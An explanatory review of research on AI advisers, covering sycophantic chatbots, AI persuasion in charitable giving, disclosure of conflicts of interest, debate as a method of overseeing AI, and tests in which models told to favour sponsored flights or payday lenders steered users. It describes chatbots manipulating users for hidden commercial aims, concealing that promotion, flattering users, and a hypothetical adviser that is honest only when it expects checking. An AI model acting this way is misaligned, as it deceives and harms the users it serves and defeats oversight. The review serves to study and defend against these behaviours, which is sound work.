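Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot moved people, on average, away from the option they were already leaning toward. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would push people further toward that option.

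About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as calculating a tax bill, while others depended on the participant's preferences or values, such as how much to save or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. After reading about each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some conversations, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards.

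Even without that instruction, an average of 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. With the instruction, the share rose to 77%.

The researchers measured the effect on decisions by comparing people who leaned in opposite directions. Without a conversation, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, and the more sycophantic one by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Where there was a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

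Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot shifted people's views by telling them things they had overlooked. Someone who leans towards a choice has probably thought of more reasons for it than against it. If 38% of what they hear counts against it, those points may be new to them, while the supporting ones repeat what they already thought. An adviser that endorsed every view and gave no opposing reasons, like the always-agreeing adviser in the earlier table, would not have this effect.

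### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no group that received neither. In the discussions of real conflicts, people rated how right they were at about 5.2 out of 7 on average after endorsement and about 4.2 after criticism. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of that gap came from endorsement making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them less so. The researchers had considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as agreement.

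Conlon and Schwardmann did have a group without advice. The more sycophantic of their two chatbots left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the other did. Both studies therefore found that more agreement keeps people closer to their original position. They differ on whether a typical chatbot leaves people more entrenched than no chatbot would, which only Conlon and Schwardmann measured.

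The tasks may also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and others, which counts against the idea that sycophancy is dangerous only where morality is involved. But their moral decisions were about things like sharing small sums or paying for a carbon offset, and none required participants to admit that they had treated someone badly. The researchers say the effects could be worse where people's identity or self-image is at stake.

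The chatbot also has more complete information in the economic tasks than in a quarrel. It receives a full description of the economic decision and can point out a cost or a rule that the user has missed, but it gets only one side of a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is probably what someone in a quarrel most needs to hear. This fits another of Conlon and Schwardmann's findings, that the balance of considerations predicted a chatbot's effect on choices better than its flattery did.

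The studies' findings on what users want are easier to reconcile. Cheng's participants preferred endorsement to criticism. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already agreeable, with a more agreeable one. They found the more agreeable one slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that difference could be due to chance. People may like some agreement but dislike too much. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the 54 other models in the study, so companies may already be close to the level that users prefer. If so, they have little reason to make their models more or less sycophantic.

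### Two experiments with donations

Donations are a useful test because the money is real and there is no correct amount. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate to Save the Children. But Maier and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot about a donation made no detectable difference to how much people gave.

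Hackenburg's team gave the AI and the canvassers the same goal, to persuade. Earlier experiments in the paper suggest why the AI did better. On political questions, it beat champion debaters while writing about 294 words per reply, compared with their 54. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than the debaters did after coaching. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply quickly, which matters less in a doorstep conversation.

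Maier and colleagues told their chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5, only that a user would ask for advice. The user had entered a lottery for £97 and had to decide beforehand how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 with no advice. Compared with no advice, the data are consistent with the chatbot having any effect from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1. The result is weak evidence that advice has no effect, but it makes a large increase unlikely.

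Participants trusted the chatbot much more than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations) and found its advice more convincing, but this didn't affect donations. One reason is that the chatbot had adapted its advice to its users, so even those who followed it had little reason to change their plans. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' average of £35.90.

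The two results are compatible because the studies differed in both the AI's goal and the comparison group. Hackenburg tested AI that was instructed to raise money and compared it with canvassers. Maier tested AI without such a goal and compared it with ordinary people and with no advice. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) used chatbots that represented a charity and found that donations were €0.97 higher for each extra point of trust. This is a correlation, and generous people may be more trusting to begin with.

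In one of Cheng's experiments, participants trusted a reply less if they believed that an AI had written it. This may not conflict with the high trust in Maier's chatbot, because Cheng's participants read identical replies under different labels, whereas Maier's read what the chatbot and the human advisers actually wrote. The chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65. People may prefer a human adviser in principle and still put more trust in a chatbot that writes more.

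Participants in Maier's experiment also thought an adviser, whether a person or a chatbot, was less manipulative the more it agreed with them. An adviser that agrees with people can therefore reduce their suspicion as well as win their acceptance.

### User welfare without a correct answer

In the choice between funds, the user is better off with the right provider whatever they want the money for. Few decisions have an option that is better whatever the user wants, so researchers need another standard for judging whether advice helped or harmed someone. There are several, and the same advice can count as helpful under one and harmful under another.

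One way to judge the advice is to ask users how they feel about their decision. Confidence and satisfaction matter to people and are easy to measure, but they are also what an agreeing adviser is best at producing. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their choices than the ordinary one did, while apparently reducing their errors by less. If confidence can rise more while accuracy improves less on questions with a correct answer, it isn't safe evidence of a good decision when there is no correct answer.

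Another standard is whether advice brings users closer to what they would choose if they knew the relevant facts, including the adviser's aim. Researchers could test this by telling participants afterwards that they had been steered and letting them choose again. The steering would look fairly harmless if most shoppers kept the promoted product, but not if many switched. The test is imperfect because people tend to defend choices they have already made, and because a conversation can change what someone wants as well as what they know.

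By this standard, endorsing a plan does no harm if the user would have kept to it after hearing everything relevant. The user in the earlier two-option example started out wrong 40% of the time, but nobody knows how often people start out wrong about quarrels or career plans. For the imagined disputes in Cheng's experiments, the verdict of Reddit readers serves as a substitute, but there was no such verdict for the real conflicts. Some of the participants in those conflicts may have been right, and a chatbot that persuaded them to apologise would not have helped them.

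Willingness to apologise or donate is partly a measure of other people's welfare. A donor who gives £20 more has £20 less, and is better off only if they value the gift more than the money. An adviser that raises donations may therefore do a great deal of good while serving its user badly. Most people would welcome a finding that advice made users more generous or more willing to make peace, but that finding would not show that the advice was good for the users themselves.

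Researchers can also wait and see how people's lives go. They need a comparison group that gets no advice, because people often seek advice when things are going badly and would have recovered anyway. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and co-authors, which concluded that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that it does not improve their well-being. Even with a comparison group, the result may depend on when researchers ask. Someone who ends a friendship on a chatbot's advice might feel relieved after a week and regret it after a year.

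## What helps users resist such advisers?

A remedy can make users more sceptical of all an adviser's recommendations or only of the bad ones. General scepticism is easier to produce, since a warning may be enough, but it makes people reject good advice too. Selective scepticism avoids this problem but requires some way of telling good advice from bad.

The earlier two-option example illustrates the difference between general and selective remedies. The user is right 60% of the time alone and gives way in 60% of disagreements with the adviser. Suppose a general remedy lowers the rate of giving way to 30% in all disagreements, while a selective one lowers it to 30% only when the advice is wrong. This table shows the user's final accuracy if the adviser's mistakes are independent of the user's.

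| Remedy | Adviser right 90% of the time | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 54% | 24% |
| General scepticism | 69% | 57% | 42% |
| Selective scepticism | 80% | 63% | 42% |

A user who is sceptical of all advice loses 9 points with the best adviser and gains 18 with the worst. Both remedies give the same result when the adviser is never right, so an experiment that uses only wrong advice can't distinguish between them. Neither helps against an adviser that always agrees with the user, because the user can resist only when the two disagree.

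### Disclosing the adviser's interest

Rules often require doctors, auditors and financial advisers to disclose conflicts of interest so that clients can discount their advice. This works only if clients can judge how much the conflict has distorted the advice and correct for it, and if disclosure doesn't make the advice worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosure can fail in both respects. In their experiment, reported in detail in Cain's dissertation of the same title, 147 students either estimated the value of jars of coins or advised the estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more when their guesses were accurate. So did some advisers, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

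| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average advice by $4. Estimators' guesses moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). Their guesses averaged almost exactly the true value, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. They earned $1.25 a round with disclosure and $1.59 without it (*p* = 0.052).

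Participants in this experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth and discounting it could make a guess worse. To avoid this problem, Cain and his colleagues ran a second experiment with 261 people and local house prices, which participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose it and $255,394 when they had to. Estimators again earned less with disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011).

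Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect the client to discount what they say, or because they feel that warning the client makes exaggeration acceptable. Follow-up studies supported the second explanation more clearly. People judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first, whereas some advisers toned down their advice after disclosure. A language model may not feel guilt, but training that rewarded it when forewarned users accepted its advice could still teach it to exaggerate.

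Estimators' failure to discount enough is less surprising. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students saw a suggested answer before giving their own. The suggestion was 50% too high or too low, such as 422 million for the US population, and their answers followed it. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low, but the warning made no significant difference.

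### Distrusting advice but following it anyway

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers as advisers and choosers. The chooser picked one of two dice to roll for prizes, and both people could see that die A offered better ones. Advisers with a conflict of interest won a roll of their own only if the chooser picked die B. Most of these advisers recommended die B, and the chooser then decided in front of them.

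When the adviser recommended die B, 53% of choosers took the advice if the adviser kept the conflict of interest secret, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. With more valuable prizes, the figures were 36% and 82%. Choosers trusted the advice less after disclosure, but they seem to have taken the disclosure as a request to choose B, and they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

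In a third experiment, 84% of choosers took die B when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 52% when the experimenters disclosed it privately in the chooser's instructions. In the first experiment, 53% had followed the advice without any disclosure. The comparison is rough because the prizes differed slightly, but it suggests that private disclosure avoided the extra pressure without making people much better at refusing. Loewenstein and colleagues report that choosers also followed bad advice less often when they could decide in private or had time to reconsider.

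The social pressure in these experiments may be weaker with AI advisers, because people usually decide in private after talking to a chatbot and may feel little obligation to help it earn a commission. But disclosure can also increase persuasion without any pressure. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

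### Disclosure by AI advisers

Tests with AI advisers have had mixed results. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment on fund providers, investors were no harder to steer when they knew the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* had participants choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that promoted those titles and 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search engine. Adding "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

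A more explicit warning worked better in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which found that chatbots persuaded people less when people knew that persuasion was the aim. The warning may have worked because it described what the chatbot was doing in the conversation. A "Sponsored" label describes the product, and the investors knew that the bank had an interest but not which provider it favoured. However, the result doesn't show whether people became more selective or just harder to persuade of anything, so an honest adviser might have lost as much influence.

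Disclosure also works only if someone who knows the adviser's aim is willing to reveal it. When the researchers in the book experiment told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of participants detected the promotion. Software could instead look for manipulation in the conversation. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, points out manipulative tactics to the user. But Akbulut and colleagues found that an adviser can be about as persuasive without such tactics. The software would then have little to detect.

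### Disclosing the adviser's accuracy

Telling users how often an adviser is right addresses their reliance more directly than telling them who pays for the adviser. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. The 545 participants guessed who was telling the truth in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could keep their own or switch. They could win $3 for a correct final answer.

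The AI's guesses were real answers from GPT-4. The researchers picked transcripts in which one, two or three of the five guesses were right, and told half of the participants how many. In the table, "switched" is the share of all guesses that participants replaced with a different guess from the AI, not the share of disagreements used elsewhere.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, undisclosed | Switched, disclosed | Final accuracy, undisclosed | Final accuracy, disclosed |
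|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When participants weren't told how accurate the advisers were, they relied on all three about equally. They expected the AI to be right on about three transcripts out of five, so learning its accuracy made a difference only when it was lower than that. Disclosure made them more sceptical of the two weaker advisers without significantly reducing their reliance on the best one. However, knowing an adviser's overall accuracy doesn't help anyone tell which of its answers are wrong.

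The benefit to accuracy is less clear. Disclosure significantly improved final accuracy only for the 40% adviser. With the worst adviser, people finished at about the same accuracy whether or not they had disclosure. Bhattacharya and colleagues say disclosure protected people from this adviser, because those without it ended up 5 points below their own first guesses and those with it did not. But the group with disclosure happened to make worse first guesses (about 25% correct, compared with 31%), so its accuracy had less room to fall.

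The experiment also prevented participants from fully using what they learned. If an adviser is right only 20% of the time, the correct answer is one of the other two contestants 80% of the time, or 40% each, so avoiding the AI's choice would have beaten most people's own guesses. But participants who had already picked the same contestant as the AI could not switch.

An accuracy figure is only useful if it applies to the user's questions. An adviser that answers honestly when it predicts that someone will check could score very well on a published test and still mislead users elsewhere. An adviser that always agrees would be as accurate as its users, so its figure could look respectable if they already knew a lot.

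General disclaimers give people even less to act on. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants read passages of advice with various disclaimers. Across 378 ratings, trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and people generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer. They rated how much the disclaimers influenced them at 3.25 out of 5, so they may have overestimated their own caution. There were too few responses to rule out modest effects.

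### Adding an opponent

Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves use the term "consultancy" for a setup in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, as in the canoe experiment. In "debate", two advisers defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The researchers hope that a false claim will be harder to defend against an opponent who knows the subject than against a judge who doesn't.

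In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked judges difficult questions about passages the judges hadn't read. The advisers were people who had the passage and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single adviser defended an answer that was correct half the time. When the researchers compared human advisers with less skilled AI ones, they found evidence that more skilled advisers made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies.

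Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor any arguments. Because that gain includes what judges learned from the quotations, the 10-point gap between debate and consultancy in the earlier study is a closer measure of the value of having an opponent.

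A later study, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024), covered more subjects, including mathematics and coding, but used language models as judges. Debate again led to better judgements than consultancy when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. It also led to better judgements than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but results were otherwise mixed. Debate is therefore less certain to help a person who has all the relevant facts but struggles to reason about them.

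When two advisers debate, being more trusting or more sceptical in general doesn't help the judge, because believing one adviser means rejecting the other. The judge can only improve by telling good arguments from bad ones. Debate could also expose an adviser that agrees with everything the user thinks, because its opponent would have to argue against the user's view. Asking the same adviser for counterarguments is a weaker substitute, since an adviser built to get its recommendation accepted has no incentive to argue well against it.

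In these experiments, one of two answers is always correct and someone competent defends it, but people who consult two chatbots have no such guarantee. Both chatbots may recommend the same bad option, and if both tend to agree with the user, the second will seem to confirm the first.

Loewenstein and colleagues report that, in experiments with human advisers, people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But this seemed to work only if they received both at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Competition for clients might give advisers another reason to be careful. After a further coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy concluded in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete this way.

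### Changing the request

A user can also limit an adviser's freedom by specifying how it should reach its recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 language models, two from OpenAI and ten with public weights. The models played a travel-booking assistant whose instructions favoured sponsored airlines. A simulated customer asked for a flight to Mumbai, and the assistant could recommend a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one for $500 to $700.

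The researchers then added one of four short instructions to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| Customer's added instruction | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
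| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table reduced sponsored recommendations, but the table itself may not be the reason. The request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that criterion alone removed most of the sponsored recommendations. The researchers didn't test a table request without it. Telling the models to choose the cheapest flight may have left them much less room to favour a sponsor than telling them to act as an "independent adviser". Gemma 4 E4B, for example, recommended the sponsored flight 46% of the time when asked to be independent and 45% of the time when it wasn't.

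The user's request for a table reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations to zero, whereas changing the company's hidden instructions to put the customer first only reduced them from 45% to 26%. The baseline figures depend on which AI model classified the replies, and for the open models they ranged from 47% to 71% on the same replies. The figures with the added instructions varied by less than 5 points.

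The same study casts doubt on the value of disclosing the size of a commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. A customer who knew the commission would therefore have learned little about how biased the recommendation was likely to be.

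Maier, Sopa and colleagues doubt that comparisons would help someone in financial distress, arguing that a desperate user is in no position to shop around. In a separate test, a user described money troubles to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The OpenAI models mentioned such a lender or loan in all 200 replies, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers didn't try any of the added instructions in this test.

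The researchers also counted promotional replies by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against these loans would count as promotion. They estimate from 30 replies that this inflated the figures by less than 2%, but that sample is too small to rule out a larger error.

These tests involved no human users, so they show that the models followed a precise request but not that users would think to make one. Users who don't suspect the assistant have little reason to tell it how to choose, and those who do may prefer an ordinary price-comparison site.

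### Checking the answer

Users can check advice independently without knowing anything about the adviser. A user who looks up the answer can accept good advice and reject bad advice, even if the adviser is persuasive or has an excellent record. Checking before a decision can prevent a mistake, whereas the feedback about correct answers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues came after the decision and could only affect reliance on later advice.

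Checking also helps against an adviser that always agrees with its user. In the two-option example, such an adviser leaves its user right on 60 questions out of 100. If the user looks up a random quarter of the answers, they correct 10 of the 40 mistakes and get 70 right. Checking only after a disagreement gains them nothing, because this adviser never disagrees. They have to check answers that they believe and the adviser has endorsed, which is when checking seems least necessary.

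Users need to check the adviser's claims against an independent source. Asking the adviser to confirm its answer gives it another chance to persuade them, and a second chatbot trained in the same way may make the same error.

For many decisions, the user can check only some of the facts behind the advice. A traveller given a table of flights can confirm the prices within a minute and choose without relying on the adviser. Someone deciding whether to end a friendship could also ask for a table, but the adviser would choose which considerations to include, and the user would have no independent list to check them against.
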